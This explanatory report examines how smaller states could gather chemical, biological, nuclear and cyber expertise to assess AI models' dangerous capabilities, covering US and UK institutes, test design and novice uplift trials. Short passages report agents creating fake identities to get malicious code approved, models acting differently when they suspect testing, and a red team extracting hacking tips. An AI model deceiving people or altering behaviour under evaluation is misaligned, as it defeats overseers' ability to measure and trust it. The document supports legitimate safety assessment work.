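# How smaller states can obtain the weapons and cyber expertise needed to assess dangerous AI capabilities

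## What a dangerous-capability assessment is, and where weapons specialists enter it

A dangerous-capability assessment is a structured test of whether an AI model gives someone meaningful help towards causing mass harm, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attacks on computer systems. The models tested are mostly large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, sometimes connected to software tools that let them take actions. AI developers run these assessments before releasing a model, and a growing number of governments now run their own.

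Assessors look for uplift, which is the extra success a person has with the model compared with the same person using other sources. Alarming facts in a model's answer are little evidence of uplift, because many models can repeat facts already in textbooks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares its models with the internet because it considers this the most accessible alternative. The most direct measurement is a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another with web search only. Drawing on experience at the UK's AI institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink point out in *Long-Form Tasks* that these studies are slow and expensive. Most assessments therefore rely on written questions that the model answers by itself, and someone then has to infer from its score what a person could do with its help.

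### Why governments want their own view

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its official name (safety institute, security institute, centre). The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) counts ten founding members of the international network these bodies formed in 2024: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. Several are middle powers, meaning states with scientific, economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China.

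According to CEPA, governments want to depend neither on the companies' own claims nor on classified assessments from Washington. The worry about the companies has some basis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the developers' published rules for when a model counts as dangerous and found them ad hoc, often resting on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. The paper cites April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model that could complete a long simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's model crossed the cyber threshold in the company's policy, and extra safeguards followed. Anthropic's model did better in the same simulation, completing six runs out of ten against two for OpenAI's, but crossed no threshold because Anthropic had never set one for cyber. An earlier version of its policy had put off the decision, and the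 next version dropped the category. Anthropic withheld the model from general release anyway, but most foreign governments had to take that decision on trust because, according to CEPA, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety.

### From threat model to answer key

An assessment starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and which of those steps an AI model could make easier. For cyber attacks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute works out harmful scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts, and then defines the capabilities a model would need to make each scenario possible.

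For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out six stages, from planning to evading detection, and classify the barriers at each as missing information, missing practical skill, physical obstacles or institutional controls. An attacker has to get through all six stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of planning competently, has a 1% chance at one later physical stage, and is certain to pass the rest. Its overall chance is 0.5%. A model that helps only with planning can raise this to 1% at most. Whether doubling a small chance matters depends on how many groups are trying, but either way whoever writes the threat model has to know which stage has the 1% chance.

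Specialists also know the alternative routes through each stage of an attack. A threat model that includes only one route per stage understates the risk when others exist. If an attacker can try several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, where each r is the chance that a given route works. Three routes at 10% each give about 27%.

A threat model that is too narrow also leaves whole categories of attacker untested. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that the field has focused on the lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglected states, terrorist groups and chemical weapons. Making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps, so a reassuring result on viruses does not apply to chemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety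 policies, credits one developer with publishing a biological and chemical threat model and naming the outside experts who helped with it. But the review criticises the threat model for tracing only one pathway to harm, with no justification for thinking that it covers the relevant ones.

The assessors then choose which steps to test. The useful ones are those that stop attackers today but that a model might plausibly help them complete. The AI Security Institute, in its plans for work on criminal misuse, calls these "load bearing activities". Biology tests seem to have focused instead on whatever is easy to put into a question. Anterola and colleagues find that existing tests concentrate on planning and on the parts of laboratory work that can be learned by reading, while two later stages with the gravest potential consequences have no agreed AI test. Someone who has worked on those stages,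 or on defending against them, is better placed to judge whether a high score on the parts that are easy to test is cause for concern.

The next step is to write the questions and the answer key, which sets out what counts as correct. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* how the UK institute did this in its early period. Each question had to relate to the threat model, take the relevant user's point of view, be clear, and be hard to answer with a quick web search. A frequent fault was that questions read more like an exam than like anything a real user would ask. The institute revised the questions and marking guidance over two or three rounds of trial answers. During these rounds, a specialist can notice that a second answer is also right, or that the official one fails in practice. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to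 Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides the faults that remain in benchmarks into ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading errors.

In a hypothetical example, an institute treats a model as dangerous if it answers at least 60% of the questions correctly, and the model under test answers exactly 60% correctly. But the answer key is wrong on 15% of the items, so the model's correct answers to those items are marked as mistakes. Its measured score is about 51% (0.60 × 0.85, ignoring chance matches with the wrong key), and it passes as safe. With this key, a model would have to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to reach the threshold. Errors in the key can also raise a score if the model has learned the same misconception as whoever wrote the key.

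Fifteen per cent is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative.

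Faults on this scale can hide a lot of ability. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six sets of physics questions. In a set of 50 on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading method. The paper also reports a larger rise on another set, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all of the rise comes from discarding questions. The first score covers 202 questions and the second 116, which works out at roughly 95 accepted answers before and 91 after.

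Any competent outsider can check a physics question by reworking the answer, but far fewer people can check a question about weapons, and some of them may not be free to say what is wrong with it.

### Elicitation, grading and the threshold

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and other means to draw out a model's best performance. Assessors who do it badly will underestimate what the model can do. Much of the work is engineering. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, for example, tune their methods separately for each model and typically average five answers per question. Specialists contribute by choosing suitable reading material and follow-up questions. Pencharz and colleagues asked models to plan a harmless genetic modification of petunias, and in some runs supplied papers that experts had picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for likely success rose by 30% with the papers, while OpenAI's o1-preview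 gained little from them. Both models date from 2024 and are out of date, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that one elicitation method suits every model.

To assess cyber capabilities, the AI Security Institute has teams of security and AI experts probe models by hand, because its automated tests often fail to show the most a sophisticated attacker could get out of a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even with this manual testing, the institute may generally underestimate what such an attacker could achieve.

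Expert time also limits how much can be graded. Persaud, Lee and colleagues turned to automated grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025) because human specialists are costly. The UK institute has a language model do most of the marking, and its experts typically mark 50 answers from each new model as a check. In the petunia test, experts reviewed a small sample of the plans that the automated grader had called feasible and marked down more than 70% of that sample. A common point of dispute was a single component that the marking guidance required each plan to name. Only someone who knows the work can judge whether such an omission would ruin the experiment or hardly matter, and Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements of this kind rested on a small set of experts.

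Automated graders can also mark correct answers wrong. In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues found a grading program that gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

Scientific graders are not enough when a model helps people draw up whole attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that recruited 527 non-expert participants or teams. Technical experts judged the science in their plans, and a separate panel with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing judged whether the plotters would get caught. A chemist or a former detective may be able to judge only one of these. At least two people from each panel marked every plan, without knowing whether a model had helped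 to write it.

A threshold is the score at which assessors agree to treat a model as dangerous, and they should set it before they see any results. Setting it takes some knowledge of how people perform on the same test. Holders of doctorates or equivalent professionals scored 38% on the AI Security Institute's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. On one virology test, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. Assessors without these figures could easily set the threshold at 60%, well above expert level, and fail to flag a very capable model as dangerous.

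Gupta and colleagues use a stricter rule. A model gives material uplift only if some measure of plan quality improves by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for plans that people write from scratch with the model and for existing plans that they revise with it. To judge whether the plans would work reliably enough, the researchers set a bar of 55%, because 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent led to actual use.

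The historical record thins out quickly after that. None of the 89 biological plots on record caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused ten or more. The nuclear threshold of 17% is based on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of material, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. That count excludes undiscovered thefts, and an intelligence service may know of cases that a university database lacks. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too thin to support any quantitative threshold for biology.

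The last task is to interpret the result against known threats. A model's ability to help novices past a certain step matters much more if a real group is stuck there. Hersman and Nelson argue that companies cannot make this judgement alone because they lack classified intelligence on state and non-state threats, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. CEPA counts access to national security information as an advantage that institutes have over developers, but institutes have that advantage only where the intelligence service shares it with them.

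### Four kinds of expertise

Specialists differ in what they know, and a state that lacks one kind may have plenty of another. The most widely available knowledge is what a trained researcher can learn from the open scientific literature. It is enough to write and check many of the questions and to do much of the grading, and any country with strong universities has people who could do this work.

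Tacit laboratory skill is practical ability that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Researchers disagree about how much it protects the world from biological weapons. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both hands-on skill and the difficulty of joining the stages of a weapons programme. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue instead that assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that an attacker needs tacit knowledge. They cite cases of people without formal expertise.

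Written tests cannot settle this argument, since they leave out the trial and error of real experiments. The AI Security Institute has gone somewhat further by having a selection of AI-written protocols checked in a laboratory. Whichever side is right, an institute seems to need people with hands-on laboratory experience, because they can tell whether instructions leave out something that practitioners never write down.

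Classified design knowledge covers the details of how weapons work and how states build them that governments keep secret by law. An assessor without it cannot write a question whose answer is secret, or recognise when a model has reached that answer by its own reasoning. Assessors can design a test that does not require this knowledge, but such a test yields no finding about weapon design. For example, the nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues used dealt with acquiring and smuggling material, and experts with long experience of nuclear reactors could judge much of it.

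Intelligence on real attackers covers who is attempting an attack, with what resources, and where they keep failing. It informs the threat model at the start of an assessment and the interpretation of results at the end, and unlike knowledge of physics, it goes out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the national security community among its partners and says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all of its methods and research objectives. An institute in another country can copy the UK's published methods and still not know which attackers those methods were designed around.

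## How the US and UK institutes reach defence scientists and classified knowledge

Most people with secret knowledge of weapons or attackers work in defence laboratories and intelligence agencies, which have their own computers and secrecy rules. An AI institute that wants their help needs an arrangement with their employers. The American institute mainly borrows specialists from other agencies. The British institute also borrows specialists, but it has hired people from intelligence and weapons inspection too, and it puts at least some of its staff through demanding security vetting.

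### The American taskforce

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body in the Department of Commerce. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to draw on agencies that deal with weapons and intelligence. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Pentagon joined through its central AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security joined through its cyber defence agency, CISA, and the National Institutes of Health also joined.

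The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that the department brought to the taskforce. They include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which belong to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, as well as Oak Ridge, Argonne, Idaho and Savannah River.

The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Members lend specialists and technical facilities, help develop new tests, and take part in joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. As of May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies.

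A laboratory's representatives on the taskforce need not be weapons specialists. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named an applied research psychologist and the head of its generative AI programme (PNNL, 2024). They are presumably useful because they understand AI testing and can find the right chemist or physicist among their colleagues. A single weapons expert would cover only one of the taskforce's fields.

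Specialists also need models to test. According to MeriTalk, the US institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had by then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

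The agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* allow CAISI to assess models before and after release, including in classified environments, and people from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased, but NIST does not break this figure down by field or say how many evaluations involved classified material.

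### Hiring and vetting in London

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it too began outside defence. In February 2025, the government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's scientific arm. It also said the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The government gave no staffing numbers or terms for either relationship.

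Another link is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership the government launched in November 2024. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, its members include universities, government departments and the intelligence agencies. Academics and intelligence staff can work together there, although the laboratory covers AI security in general, not only model testing.

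The institute has also hired people with this experience. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a staff of roughly 100 that includes former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers. The institute's interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. People with this background know what their former agency could contribute and whom to ask, although they don't bring its files with them.

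The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* sets out the vetting for a post on its chemical and biological team. The successful candidate must pass Security Check, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK, and then Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten and is for people who regularly handle top secret material without supervision. The institute sponsors applicants through both, and the person hired must keep the clearance to stay in the job.

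Residence rules like these exclude many of the world's AI researchers, and money cannot shorten the wait. They probably don't apply to every post, because The New York Times reports that the leader of the institute's red team is a 25-year-old American who came after attending Harvard. The chem-bio post requires machine learning and computational biology, and experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence is a bonus. The recruit joins a team that already has virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts.

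Most posts at the UK institute pay between £65,000 and £145,000, far less than AI companies pay. The New York Times contrasts the institute's £360 million of government backing with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026, but the British figure appears to cover several years. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares annual budgets and puts CAISI's at about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the gap in resources, because TRAINS members lend CAISI people and equipment that its own budget would not cover.

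### One assessment from model to report

Suppose an American developer has finished a new model, and the government wants to know whether the model could help someone past a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, but keeps secret which step is difficult. The published terms and a few known examples indicate how the assessment could proceed.

Under its agreement, the developer gives CAISI access to the model before release, preferably to a version with the safeguards removed. A model with safeguards may refuse to answer, and testers learn little about its capabilities from a refusal. Breaking the safeguards takes time. The British red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. If the developer removes the safeguards in advance, the specialists can use that time to test the model on chemistry.

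A chemist at a US national laboratory or the UK's Dstl drafts the question and the answer key. The institute's own staff turn the draft into a repeatable test and try to draw out the model's best performance. The question may be classified even if the model fails to answer it, because it would reveal which step the government considers difficult, so everyone who sees it needs clearance. The chemist already has clearance through the laboratory, but an AI engineer hired from industry usually does not. An institute that starts vetting only when a dangerous model appears will therefore be too late.

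Assessors also need a secure place to run the test, because they cannot send a classified question over an ordinary connection to a company's servers, where the company's staff might read it. The model has to run either on a government computer approved for secrets or on a company system with equivalent approval. NIST does not specify which of these the agreements provide for.

Developers sometimes put their models on government machines. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Los Alamos is using the models rather than assessing them, but the technical arrangement for an assessment could be similar. However, each extra copy gives thieves another target. CSIS warns that unreleased models are valuable to foreign spies, who tend to go after whichever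 partner has the weakest security. A developer therefore has reason to hand over a copy only if it trusts the government to keep that copy secure.

In March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods become good enough for classified questions, developers and governments may have less need to hand over sensitive material.

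Secure computing also has to contain the model. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on two leading models had taken deceptive actions during routine cyber tests. One created fake online identities to get a human to approve malicious code it had written for a live website, according to The Indian Express. The attempts failed, and the institute stopped them. A computer with no outside connection would have prevented the agents from reaching anyone, but it would also rule out tests that require a model to search the web.

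Cleared officials can read all the test results, but the company engineers who could fix the model may have no clearance. Someone therefore has to write a version of the findings that leaves out classified details but is specific enough to act on. NIST mentions regular feedback through TRAINS and voluntary improvements by developers, but not how evaluators produce such a version. The British institute also passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

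The public sees the least of the UK institute's findings. By January 2026 the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Otherwise it mostly reported on groups of unnamed models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of testing this way, reporting for example that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. A foreign government can use such results to learn how fast the danger is growing, but not whether a model its citizens are about to use is safe.

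Cyber results seem easier to publish than chemical or biological ones. The institute published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company withheld from general release in April 2026. The findings concerned a simulated corporate network, and a report can describe how far a model got through such a network without teaching anyone how to attack a real one.

### Access depends on permission

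With standing agreements, an institute does not have to negotiate again each time a company finishes a model, and both sides have time to learn whether the other keeps its word. The British institute has had a long time to build this trust, since it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That history probably helped it get access to Mythos.

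But the access is voluntary. The New York Times reports that the British institute has no regulatory power and does not receive information on how leading models are trained. CAISI's position is also insecure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, and Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, which are usually not legally binding.

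The British institute has also found that a company's consent may not be enough for it to test a model. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter that month, the institute cited Anthropic as saying that nobody outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Without access during this period, the institute could not use its cleared staff or its links with Dstl to assess the model.

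On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts of the earlier loss of access differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed losing access to more than the one model. Narayan did not list every model under test, so Mythos 5.1 may or may not be among them. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

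The administration influences companies as well as foreign governments. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of partners who receive their most capable cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. But the administration had earlier blocked two Anthropic models on national security grounds and restored access only after weeks of negotiation.

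### Secret results and changing missions

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that shifted American AI testing towards the intelligence community. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to create a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

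CAISI's reports had not reappeared by November, according to the Associated Press. The new framework is not public either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would know its details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the finished version was still unpublished. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

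Keeping the questions secret makes sense because attackers can use a published test as a guide and developers can train their models on it. But mistakes in a secret test are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors. The government already funds these centres, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Using them would probably catch more errors, although foreign governments would still have to trust the result.

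The American institute's name and leadership have both changed. In April 2026 the government removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware relays a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. In October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new body for AI policy.

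The agencies have nevertheless continued to cooperate. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, CISA and an NSA centre for AI security jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The working relationships behind TRAINS may be more stable than the institute's leadership, although the document contains advice for developers and no test results.

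The British institute's mission has changed less. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but that its existing work would continue. Its ties to the security agencies are still growing. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work together on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents.

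## Assessing biological and chemical risk

An AI institute that cannot call on a laboratory like Dstl or Lawrence Livermore needs to know how much it could assess with civilian scientists. In biology and chemistry, this depends partly on the type of test, because each type requires people with different experience. Assessors use written questions, model-written laboratory instructions graded by specialists, and trials in which beginners attempt real experiments.

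### Questions and protocols

The UK's AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one on biology and one on chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. A scientist with a doctorate in the right subject could probably write most of the questions. Models first beat the institute's biology experts at the start of 2024. By late 2025, the institute reported, the best model scored 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% to their 38%. Models had a smaller lead in chemistry, but it was growing quickly.

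Some of the questions ask what to do when an experiment goes wrong. On the biology questions of this kind, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. Other questions include a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, and are worded as a beginner would ask for help. Models overtook the experts on these in mid-2025. The people who write such questions need to know which mistakes beginners make, so a university teaching laboratory is probably a better place to find them than a defence ministry.

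If every new model beats the experts, asking more questions of the same kind does little to help an institute judge whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. The scores also don't show whether a beginner could act on the answers.

Protocol tests come a little closer to that. The AI Security Institute asks models to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and an automated grader marks it out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The marking guidance has to come from specialists who have carried out the procedure or a similar one, and they are scarcer than people who could write a general biology question.

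The institute also tested non-experts and found that those who wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, about 34% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet group did, the figure for the model group would be about 82%. These two cases would worry a government to very different degrees, but the institute gave only the ratio.

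In newer tests, a model uses software tools to do the computing side of a biologist's work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with biologists who have a doctorate, at least one year of molecular biology and two years of coding. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity. People who know both molecular biology and coding are harder to find than virologists or programmers, but they work in ordinary universities and companies.

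Specialised software for biological design is a further concern. Using it well currently takes deep expertise, but RAND, an American research organisation, warns that AI agents may lower this requirement and that few tests examine whether agents can choose and run such software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, adds that AI can lower barriers without advancing the science, by putting existing capabilities within reach of more people.

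UK AISI has started to work on this. It published two studies in October 2026, according to its news page, *Updates on AISI's work*. The first tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than their makers hope. The second examined protein models that anyone can download. It found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

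### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests based on questions and protocols don't measure whether a person can do the work by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 153 participants.

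The researchers recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants came to the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

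Participants received a goal for each of five tasks and had to work out the method themselves. They picked materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Three core tasks, including keeping human cells alive in culture, together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some biology answers. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

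Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

So few people finished the whole sequence that Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore more than double a novice's chances or reduce them, although they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate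 steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people get further through the work, but it did not lead more of them to finish.

The trial provides some evidence for both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show things about handling cells that text leaves out. The AI group was less convinced that the models were helping in the eighth week than in the second. On one task the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, errors a novice is unlikely to notice. But both groups did much better than expected at cell culture, the task the researchers had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor.

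The AI Security Institute reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In their randomised trial, Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. The trial deserves more weight, because the institute's summary gives no numbers and keen participants may both use the model more and work harder.

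Even so, the trial does not settle the matter for newer models. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (from a completion rate of 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial's models are also old, mostly dating from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 thirteen months after the trial finished. Users have also had more practice with AI since the trial. Participants had four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The trial did not cover agents that operate specialised software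 or laboratory equipment.

Other limitations made the participants' work easier than a real attacker's would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

A trial like this is too slow for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. The laboratory work lasted eight weeks and the paper appeared six months later, whereas developers try to finish their assessments within weeks. Such a trial is more useful for calibrating cheaper tests. If models that beat virologists on written tests gave novices only a modest advantage in the laboratory, assessors can take that into account when they interpret the next high score, at least until someone repeats the trial with current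 models. A middle power with a good university could do so, but it would need a suitable laboratory, an ethics board, statisticians and experts to advise on what is safe to publish.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Developers turn such results into decisions by comparing them with thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had also judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, did not reach CB-2, because of weaknesses it considered disqualifying. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses, which Anthropic says limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

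The two thresholds require different assessors. Some specialists could already make known weapons, so the main worry is that a model could bring many more people up to their level. Trials with novices provide direct evidence on this. For novel weapons, the assessor has to judge whether the model can contribute what only a few leading researchers could. A trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence on that, so the assessor would need some of those researchers to work with the model on hard problems and identify where it fails.

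A company can also "treat" a model as having reached CB-1, and add safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that it has. Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic had already applied to its Fable models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how this works in two models from November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. The UK institute tested the underlying model before release, which suggests it had recovered its access to Anthropic's newest systems.

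Both of the November models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This is a particular concern for biology assessors, because a model may give less help when it recognises a weapons question as a test.

A government that borrows a company's thresholds also depends on the company not to change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an update to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a change may well be an improvement, but "not reached" can then mean different things for two models released a few months apart. A government that wants to compare them needs its own threshold.

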